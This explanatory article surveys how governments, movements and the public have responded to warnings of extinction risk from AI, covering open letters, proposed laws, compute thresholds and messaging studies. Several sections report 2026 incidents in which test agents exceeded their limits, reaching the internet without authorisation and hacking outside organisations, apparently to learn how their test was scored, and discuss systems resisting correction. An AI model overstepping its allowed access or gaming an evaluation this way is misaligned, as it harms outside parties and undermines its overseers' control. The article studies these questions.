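# How governments, courts and movements have responded to warnings of existential risk from AI

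## The concern, the proposals and a test of influence

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that very capable AI systems could cause human extinction or permanently leave humanity without control of its future. Some AI researchers, company heads and campaigners have argued in open letters, testimony and public resignations that governments should act on this risk now. Their proposals range from a duty to publish safety documents to a worldwide ban on building certain systems. Governments have passed many AI laws, many of them for reasons unrelated to extinction.

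Legal texts rarely use the word "existential". American statutes tend to refer to catastrophic risk, usually defined by a number of deaths or an amount of damage. The European Union's AI Act refers to systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Loss of control is narrower and covers AI systems that act against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot stop or correct. Even a permanent loss of control would not have to end in extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes outcomes ranging from dystopian futures to the complete marginalisation of humanity.

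### The argument in outline

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better machines, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The idea stayed theoretical for over half a century, as *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) observes, but several companies now pursue it openly. This is now usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems with little human involvement. The feared end point is superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability in most or all cognitive fields.

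Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give a detailed recent account of how this could happen; their co-authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies. Each generation of AI does more of the research that produces the next, so research labour grows as AI improves. Whether this loop speeds up depends on r, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because research labour then grows faster than new discoveries become harder, and fades if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from past AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. That result depends heavily on the second condition, since experiments need computing hardware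 and a large training run can take three months or more. The evidence on whether hardware would slow progress is mixed. The wider argument does not require an explosion, since AI systems could also overtake people slowly, though that would give everyone more time to prepare.

Greater ability would matter less if developers could be sure of their systems' goals. But they train a model by rewarding some outputs and discouraging others, rather than writing its goals directly, so what it learns can differ from what they intended. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This is harmless in a game, but the worry is that money, computing power and freedom from interference would help a far more capable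 system reach a slightly wrong goal, and that the system would resist correction.

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind, because agents still lost track of long tasks. Chan and colleagues recount that the following summer roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, each meant to work alone on cybersecurity tests, coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. The incident is good evidence that agents can exceed the limits their operators set, but much weaker evidence that they could resist people determined to shut them down.

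Competition discourages caution because safeguards take money and time, and a developer that slows down alone may lose its place to one that does not. Bengio and colleagues expect such pressures on the firms that deploy AI as well as on those that build it. These pressures could cause harm even if no AI system rebels. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts passively ceding control as a form of loss of control, alongside AI systems actively undermining it. Companies and armies could hand over decisions one at a time because their rivals had already done so.

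Nobody can measure how likely this is, and estimates vary enormously. The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers how probable they think it is that AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Answers from December 2024, which AI Impacts did not publish until September 2026, had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts received replies from only about a tenth of the 19,874 addresses it contacted, and worried researchers may have been more willing to answer. Staff of the leading companies, who publish less than they used to, were probably underrepresented.

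Other sources give a wider range of estimates. An earlier forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI with human values, puts it above 10% within a decade in the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on second-hand lists, reports individual estimates from under 0.01% to 99.9%, which differ partly because people mean different things by doom. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause catastrophe by 2030, but financial losses above $100 billion were enough to count as a catastrophe, so these figures are not estimates of extinction.

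Some critics object to the terms of the debate. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare existential-risk advocates with accelerationists, who regard regulation itself as the threat, and with scholars who put present harms such as surveillance and racial bias first. They argue that each camp describes the technology's course as fixed in advance, so fewer policies seem possible. They also argue that existential-risk advocates drift towards centralised control.

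### From disclosure to prohibition

The proposals form a ladder. Each step up takes more of the decision out of the developer's hands.

| Proposal | What it would do | Existing law it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | Developers publish a written policy on which dangers they test for and what they do when they find them | Risk disclosure by listed companies |
| Incident reporting | Developers tell a public authority when something goes seriously wrong | Aviation occurrence reporting |
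| Independent audits | Outsiders check whether developers do what they claim | Audits of company accounts |
| Emergency stop powers | An authority can order a halt to a system or a training run | The power to ground an aircraft type |
| Licensing | Nobody may train or release certain models without prior permission | Drug approval and nuclear reactor licensing |
| Temporary pause | All developers stop work above a set limit, for a period or until they meet a condition | The moratorium on commercial whaling |
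| Ban on superintelligence | Nobody may build it | The Biological Weapons Convention |

Requiring safety frameworks would demand the least of companies, since many already write them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. A company can usually rewrite its own framework, so a duty to publish does not by itself make the contents strict. Incident reporting produces facts that a company might prefer to keep private. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that California's SB 53 already includes loss of control among the incidents that developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, must report. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider going further and requiring companies to tell governments and outside auditors how far they have automated their own research. They reason that companies use these systems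 internally first, so much could change before anyone outside noticed.

Licensing requires a developer to wait for official approval, whereas a stop power lets it carry on until an official intervenes. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) explain that prevention is worth more when a harm is irreversible or arrives too fast for a response, but that it requires the regulator to predict the harm and may restrict far too much. Extinction is the extreme case, since nobody would be left to learn from it. This probably explains why people who accept the argument lean towards the stricter proposals, and why people who doubt it consider even licensing a very heavy burden.

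A national pause or ban, such as the ban on superintelligence proposed in a bill in the US Congress, leaves developers in other countries free to continue. An international one depends on verification, the parties' means of checking that the others comply. Support for slowing down extends beyond campaign groups. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. "Slowing or stopping" covers different degrees of restriction, so the figure does not show how many want a full halt.

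The comparisons with existing law are also disputed. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, point to nuclear weapons and infectious disease as global risks that governments have managed before. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that limiting who has nuclear weapons is the only option because no defence exists against them, whereas AI leaves room for defensive work such as finding and patching software flaws. Restrictions on a model can also remove useful abilities along with dangerous ones.

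### Deciding which models count

Most of these measures need a rule for which models they cover, and there is no agreed test of dangerousness. Legislators have often fallen back on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation, counted in operations, above which a legal duty applies. The usual rule of thumb is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula as an approximation for some "dense"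 language models, which use every parameter to process every token.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10¹¹) on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10¹³) takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is six times the product of the two numbers. Such a run would be hard to hide, because at the chip speeds and usage rates in the European Commission's own examples, it would keep 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors busy for about six weeks.

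The result falls between two thresholds used in recent policy. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶ (Ansari, *Beyond Training*, 2026). Treaty drafts differ even more. Of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), four set numerical thresholds. The drafts by Al Ramiah and by Scher would prohibit training this model. Those by Miotti and by Aguirre set their prohibition at 10²⁷ and would subject the model to licensing or monitoring.

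The rule covers only training, and Ansari points out that the thresholds built on it do not count computation spent when a model is in use. A model that makes repeated attempts at a problem, or reasons at length before answering, might achieve with 10²⁴ training operations what would otherwise take 10²⁶. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests measuring a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and usage computation. A developer that counts only the initial text also leaves out later rounds of training. The European Commission tells developers to include fine-tuning, but they may omit the computation behind a larger "parent" model whose outputs train a smaller one. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula overstates the total unless the developer counts just the active ones.

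A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), training computation for leading systems has doubled about every six months, a tenfold rise in roughly 20 months. Regulators also rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. Ansari concludes that thresholds remain useful for identifying models that deserve a closer look, but cannot on their own regulate what happens after training.

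### Four stages of effect

A proposal can move towards law without changing anyone's conduct, so it helps to distinguish four stages of influence. A warning reaches the agenda when officials raise the concern themselves, in a speech or a hearing. It reaches text when the concern enters an adopted document, such as a summit declaration or a statute. It becomes a duty when that text binds someone, and it comes into use when an authority applies or enforces the duty. A non-binding declaration and a statute that has not yet taken effect are both still at the text stage.

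A measure's progress does not show that warnings of existential risk drove it. National security, competition, child safety and electricity bills also give politicians reasons to regulate AI, and any of them might have produced the same rule. Curl and Rozenshtein put the number of AI bills in US states in 2025 at over 1,200, of which almost 150 passed, but the bills' subjects ranged from deepfakes to rogue systems, so the totals do not measure the warnings' influence. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, concern about present harms, rather than speculative future ones, informed the EU AI Act. The test for each measure is therefore whether it would have come anyway for another reason.

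A proposal's date helps show whether the warnings influenced it, because a proposal older than the warnings cannot have originated with them. Its scope also helps, since a rule's limits often reflect the problem its drafters had in mind, as does comparison with places that adopted the same rule without the same debate. Politicians' statements about their motives are weaker evidence because they choose how to frame an issue partly to win votes. An official may cite national security when the real fear is extinction, or cite extinction when the aim is to protect local firms.

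To illustrate the test, suppose a country passes a Data Centre Resilience Act. Operators must register any AI data centre that draws more than 100 megawatts, be able to cut its power within an hour of a government order, and report any AI system that escapes its operator's control. During the debate, the minister quotes a scientist's warning about extinction, and the act's preamble mentions loss of control. The concern has reached the agenda and the text, and operators also have a duty once the act takes effect. In the first year, the government orders two power cuts, both during heatwaves, and receives no reports of escaped systems.

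It then emerges that the electricity grid's operator had asked for the register and the cut-off two years before the scientist spoke. A neighbouring country adopted both without discussing extinction. The 100-megawatt limit also suits a concern about strain on the power network far better than one about a model's abilities. Those two provisions would very probably have come without the warning, and the act has so far been used only for the grid. The reporting provision looks different, because the grid did not need it, no earlier draft contained it, and its wording follows the scientist's testimony. The warning plausibly led to this legal duty, but the reporting provision has not yet been used.

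## How expert warnings and AI incidents reach officials

Between 2023 and 2026, AI researchers, campaigners and company staff issued public warnings about extinction or loss of control. Officials often repeated the concern within weeks but rarely took up the proposed remedy.

### Open letters, 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose one if the laboratories did not act quickly. Companies and outside experts would use the time to agree on safety rules. The letter also proposed lasting measures such as new regulators, tracking of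 large computing clusters and liability for harm. More than 31,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

In April, twelve members of the European Parliament (2023) working on the EU's AI Act published a reply. They shared some of the concerns and disagreed with the "more alarmist statements", but accepted what they took to be the core message, that such fast progress needed political attention. They promised rules within the AI Act for foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many uses, but did not endorse a pause. They also asked Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and US President Joe Biden to convene a summit. Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two members leading the Parliament's work on the act, called the demand for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist", according to Fox News.

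The letter's influence here is hard to separate from ChatGPT's. The twelve members wrote that public access to powerful AI had made them reconsider their work, and negotiations on the act had begun well before the letter. ChatGPT had already given lawmakers a reason to write new rules, and the letter probably strengthened that reason.

No pause followed the Future of Life Institute's letter. Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies, which he thought were in a "race to the bottom". The institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) cited a stronger EU draft, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. These events came after the letter, but that does not show that the letter caused them. In the same document, the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter,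 complained that no new laws had passed.

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no measures, so people who disagreed about policy could sign it. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton as signatories, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but no leaders of Meta signed.

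The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared the statement online and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". Six days earlier he had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) lists existential threats among the risks they discussed. All three then signed the statement. Sunak had therefore discussed the risk privately with AI executives before the statement gave him an occasion to speak about it publicly. His policy did not change at once. According to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*, the government still planned to leave AI to existing regulators.

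In September 2023, von der Leyen read the whole sentence to the European Parliament (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). Most of what she proposed next had little to do with extinction. She urged lawmakers to adopt the AI Act quickly, called for a global expert panel like the one on climate change, and welcomed the voluntary rules that seven American companies had accepted. She also announced that AI start-ups could train models on the EU's supercomputers, which would tend to speed up development.

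Von der Leyen's speech shows that the warning had reached the agenda, but it is weak evidence of any further effect. The European Commission had already proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the statement. The expert panel is more likely to have resulted from the warning, although she wanted it to study AI's benefits as well as its risks. The clearest change was in the Commission's vocabulary. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, points out that Commission documents from 2021 do not list societal collapse among AI's risks.

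Warnings also reach government when the people who issue them take official roles. In October 2024 Bengio, who had signed both letters, became chair of a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). Such a role may matter more than a quotation in a speech, because its holder helps write the text.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement with a stricter demand than its pause letter and a broader coalition behind it. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories including Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan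 Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, evangelical leaders and Prince Harry. The institute's website has counted 134,015 signatures, more than four times the pause letter's total.

This breadth did not persuade the White House. Its AI adviser, David Sacks, argued in late 2025 that the threat from AI was Orwellian rather than existential, according to Improve the News' *David Sacks Says AI Threat is 'Orwellian' Not Existential*. On 3 September 2026, more than ten months after the statement, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams, the bill would make the ban permanent and immediately pause advanced development. That is stricter than the statement, which left room for lifting the prohibition. By September, AI agents had broken into real companies, so the statement was not the only likely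 influence on the bill.

### The agent incidents of 2026

The best-known incident is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 by OpenAI agents taking cybersecurity tests. It went on for days, and according to Common Dreams nobody knew until Hugging Face raised the alarm. METR, a research group that evaluates AI agents, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part, and that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored.

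Later that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests with a faulty set-up. One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Other incidents involved the Australian Medicare portal and US government websites. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed the US sites over the summer.

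Before these incidents, critics could fairly say that warnings about loss of control rested on theory and laboratory examples. Bareis and colleagues examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They argue that people can judge how plausible such futures are but can't prove or disprove them. But they searched for papers in September 2024, almost two years before the attack on Hugging Face.

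Politicians treated the incidents as evidence of the danger from AI. On 3 September, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called the agents' behaviour a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, went further, writing to congressional leaders that rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the havoc such systems could cause, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

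Their doubts concerned "our cyber infrastructure", and the state sponsors also wrote about digital infrastructure and essential systems. This danger is narrower than extinction, and the incidents are much better evidence for it. They show agents exceeding their limits and a leading developer failing to notice for days, but not agents resisting shutdown or trying to harm people. Hacking was presumably part of the assignment in a cybersecurity test, though hacking Hugging Face was not, so the attack is weaker evidence of spontaneous hostility than it would have been if the agents' task hadn't involved hacking.

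A made-up example shows how much such evidence should change someone's mind. Suppose a sceptic thinks extinction would require three things: agents that defy their limits (50% likely), agents too capable for people to stop (20% likely, given the first) and an outcome that kills everyone (10% likely, given the other two). Multiplying these gives a 1% chance of extinction. If the incidents make the first step certain, that chance doubles to 2%. It can rise further only if the incidents also raise the sceptic's estimates for the later steps.

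Amodei has argued that they should. In his September 2026 essay, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. The forecast comes from the head of one of the companies involved, and the damage it describes is still financial. A sceptic could reply that several of the incidents look like ordinary security failures, which better isolation would prevent. That fits the advice of Bareis and colleagues to study how AI systems connect to the world around them before imagining the worst outcome. However, the developers who failed to isolate their agents are among the best-funded in the world and knew the risk, which is some reason for pessimism about more capable systems.

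### Warnings from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, about two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* quotes their warning that they "could be close to automating AI research". They also warned that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026).

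Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that these tools were meant for slowing down AI development if that ever became necessary. The next day, CNN left out that condition in its headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a first-day copy of the list of signatories, which had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, nearly half, while OpenAI employed 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total later reached 1,324. The statement came partly from management, since the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026), and Amodei (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026).

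The statement cannot have prompted the Frontier Act, a bipartisan House bill on safety oversight of the largest developers, because its sponsors had already proposed it on 23 July. Congress paid much more attention in September, after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned. He wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence, and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post had 153 million views in 36 hours, according to Common Dreams. He focused more on blaming the race between companies than on proposing a policy. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who both still worked at Anthropic, publicly supported the substance of his warning. Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

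In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which followed on 12 September, Amodei asked for more than the employees had. He wanted companies to slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks could keep up. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) lists his three steps as outside evaluators embedded in the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other companies. Altman promised the same for OpenAI, while Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay in general terms. Common Dreams reports that other chief executives were less supportive.

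Within a week of the staff warnings, several members of Congress from both parties were promoting AI bills, many of which predated the warnings. Solender writes that the warnings had "breathed new life into existing bipartisan proposals", including the Frontier Act and a bill requiring a human-operated "kill switch". The warnings did not bring the bills to a vote. The Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and signalled that the House would take no action on AI before a six-week recess. More than 100 Democrats asked him to cancel the recess.

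President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX", but signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with company heads before the end of the month. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, spoke of "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives", and France planned an emergency session of the Security Council. A group of heads of state issued a joint statement, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", and the Future of Life Institute responded to it on 28 September.

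By December Sanders was citing experts directly, telling the Senate that many of the world's most knowledgeable people said humans could not control AI. He wanted the government to treat AI development as a national emergency. But lawmakers still had no clear consensus on the core of a federal law, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

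### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Sacks had offered another explanation for the warnings in October 2025, when he accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage.

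Warnings of extinction could benefit AI companies in three ways. First, a company that says its product could end civilisation is also telling investors and customers that the product is powerful. Second, the warnings could lead to expensive rules, which favour companies that can afford them. A safety audit costing $10 million a year would hardly matter to a company with revenue of $20 billion, but it would take half the budget of a start-up that spends $20 million. Third, politicians who worry about extinction may spend less time on discrimination, deepfakes or the market power of large technology companies.

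Kayser-Bril makes the third argument in most detail. He writes that tobacco companies asked for more research whenever evidence of harm appeared, whereas AI companies draw attention to harms that have not happened yet. He notes that none of the executives who signed the pause letter followed it. His main example of the strategy's success is von der Leyen's speech, in which she moved within moments from extinction to voluntary rules. He says she later pushed to weaken the AI Act. He thinks company heads probably saw that the story worked and kept telling it, and he considers a secret plan unlikely.

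This account fits the events of May 2023 fairly well. Three chief executives discussed existential threats and voluntary measures with a prime minister, then signed a one-sentence statement that committed them to nothing. It fits the European Parliament less well, because the twelve members who answered the pause letter promised additional rules for the companies' most important products. Warning of catastrophe would also be a very strange way to market a product. Kayser-Bril himself observes that even the nuclear industry always played down that risk.

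In *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, Boine answers the charge of hype by saying that OpenAI's founders set out to build human-level AI from the start and that most of its early staff joined because they believed in that mission. This is a good answer to the claim that the companies only pretend to believe in what they are building. But sincere people can still prefer rules that suit their employer, and the beliefs of early staff are weak evidence about a company now worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

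Commercial interest cannot be the whole explanation for the warnings, because some come from people outside the companies. Hinton left Google so that he could speak more freely, and Coxon gave up a job at one of the leading companies before making his accusation. Most of the prominent signatories of the superintelligence statement have no evident stake in an AI company, and many would lose nothing if the companies shut down, unlike Altman or Amodei. This doesn't prove the warnings right, since independent people can be wrong and campaign groups need attention too.

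The White House has given different versions of the objection. Sacks claimed that fear of AI would bring Anthropic favourable regulation. Trump, in the same post that called the danger a hoax, asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Both could be right about different rules. Licensing every developer could protect the incumbents, while a ban on superintelligence would end their most ambitious projects. The Frontier Act is closer to a ban than to licensing, at least in who bears the burden, because it concentrates on the largest developers and leaves smaller rivals alone.

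A company's request is more credible when it would place a burden on the company that its rivals could avoid. A request for embedded evaluators partly meets this test, because the evaluators would see what a company might prefer to hide, and Anthropic promised to accept them before any competitor had agreed to. But the promise is voluntary, and Anthropic could withdraw it.

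## Whether warnings of extinction move the public

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but experiments suggest that the risk of extinction is one of the least persuasive arguments for doing something about it. Someone can worry about AI without supporting stricter rules, or tell a pollster they support them without ever signing a petition or writing to a representative.

### What the polls measure

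In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans said that AI had been developing "too fast". A few months earlier, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents thought AI was advancing too quickly. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. These voters agreed much less about who should regulate AI.

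These answers do not measure how many people fear extinction. People who expect to lose their jobs would say "too fast", as would people who expect human extinction, and worry about jobs is very common. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that about seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs.

People tend to agree with warnings of extinction when pollsters ask about them directly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that in July 2023, 70% of American voters endorsed the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did so in a 2024 survey. Respondents can agree with the statement without giving anything up or choosing between AI and other problems.

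Support for regulation is broad. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% of respondents, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Only 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next decade, while 42% expected a negative one.

Polls contain much less evidence of action, and the action they do record tends to be personal. In June 2026, 42% of British adults said they deliberately limited how much AI they used, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*. Their main reasons were privacy and security, which have little to do with extinction, and using a chatbot less puts no pressure on legislators.

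### Which messages prompt people to act

In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). They wrote 18 messages, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

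This method is called maximum difference scaling. It forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can call everything important. Each message appeared about 3,500 times. If people picked one as most compelling 1,400 times and as least compelling 700 times, a simple score would be the difference divided by the number of appearances (700/3,500), or 0.2. A message picked equally often as most and least compelling would score zero.

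Of the six themes, jobs ranked first and children also did very well. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. It did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, ranking fourth. Weapons of mass destruction did better than existential risk, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so people do not reject every message about mass death.

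The scores are relative, so one theme must rank last even if all six would move people to protest. The test also didn't require anyone to sign anything. Three messages per theme are a small sample of what a campaigner could say. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health score, while the other two messages on that theme averaged about zero.

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological barriers to explain why extinction does badly:

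- People avoid reminders of their own death, and become defensive when they meet one.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic.
- People engage more easily with information that they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms affect how people respond to warnings about AI. The fear of death is probably the least convincing explanation, because participants in their focus groups repeatedly brought up teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots, and those deaths made the subject of children more compelling. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, as successful public communication, and they attribute its success to many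 viewers' memories of bombed cities. If that is right, the lack of any personal connection matters more than the subject of death.

They work for the agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI risk. They accept that AI could cause extinction and want strong regulation, so they have no obvious reason to make the warnings look weak. But the result supports the strategy they recommend, which is to campaign on jobs and children and use the pressure to win safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, measures that could also reduce catastrophic risk. They admit that such a campaign could end with shallow measures, such as age limits for chatbots. In their focus groups, people who feared for their own work often thought it was up to them to retrain and rarely connected the fear to politics,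 which suggests a problem with campaigning on jobs.

Extinction also came last in a British trial. Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, reportedly registered its plans in advance, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI, and then measured their willingness to act. According to a 2026 secondary account, environmental harm scored 100 on an index of that willingness, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, according to the same account. This might help explain the order, since it is easier to be angry about pollution from a data centre than about a machine that does not exist yet.

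The account does not give a formula for the index. A top score of exactly 100 suggests that scores are scaled to the strongest theme, in which case 14 is not the percentage of people who would act. Scores scaled this way would also not show how large the effects were. Environmental harm and extinction would score 100 and 14 whether they raised willingness by 7 points and 1 point or by 0.7 and 0.1. The trial did at least record some behaviour, since more than a quarter of the participants reportedly signed a real petition for AI regulation.

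In its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects, Social Change Lab described a design with eight groups and outcomes such as signing a petition or joining a campaign. It also warned that messages that work in an experiment might fail outside it. The organisation's recent funders included the Climate Emergency Fund, which is a reason to check how the trial's texts presented environmental harm, though it does not undermine a randomised result.

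The British and American results suggest that extinction is a poor opening message in both countries, but not that any one alternative works everywhere. Jobs ranked first among the themes tested in the United States but well behind the environment in Britain, and the American test had no environmental theme.

### Longer arguments

A single sentence is unlikely to persuade people that AI could cause extinction, because the argument has several steps. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used longer texts in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Between January and May 2026, they tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions, and found little or no immediate effect. A separate group of 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI.

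After the reading, that group had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The result for loss of control, the subject closest to the extinction argument, was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, and asked different questions before and after the reading about both safety testing and loss of control. The different questions might explain some of the lost confidence in testing and could have hidden a real change in views on loss of control, so the finding about AI's overall effect on society is firmer.

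Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discussed the risk of extinction from AI at an event of about an hour at Harvard in March 2026. He spoke for 13 minutes, then answered objections from a moderator and questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-wrote with the moderator, compares 89 people's estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from the 40–60% range before the event to the 60–80% range afterwards.

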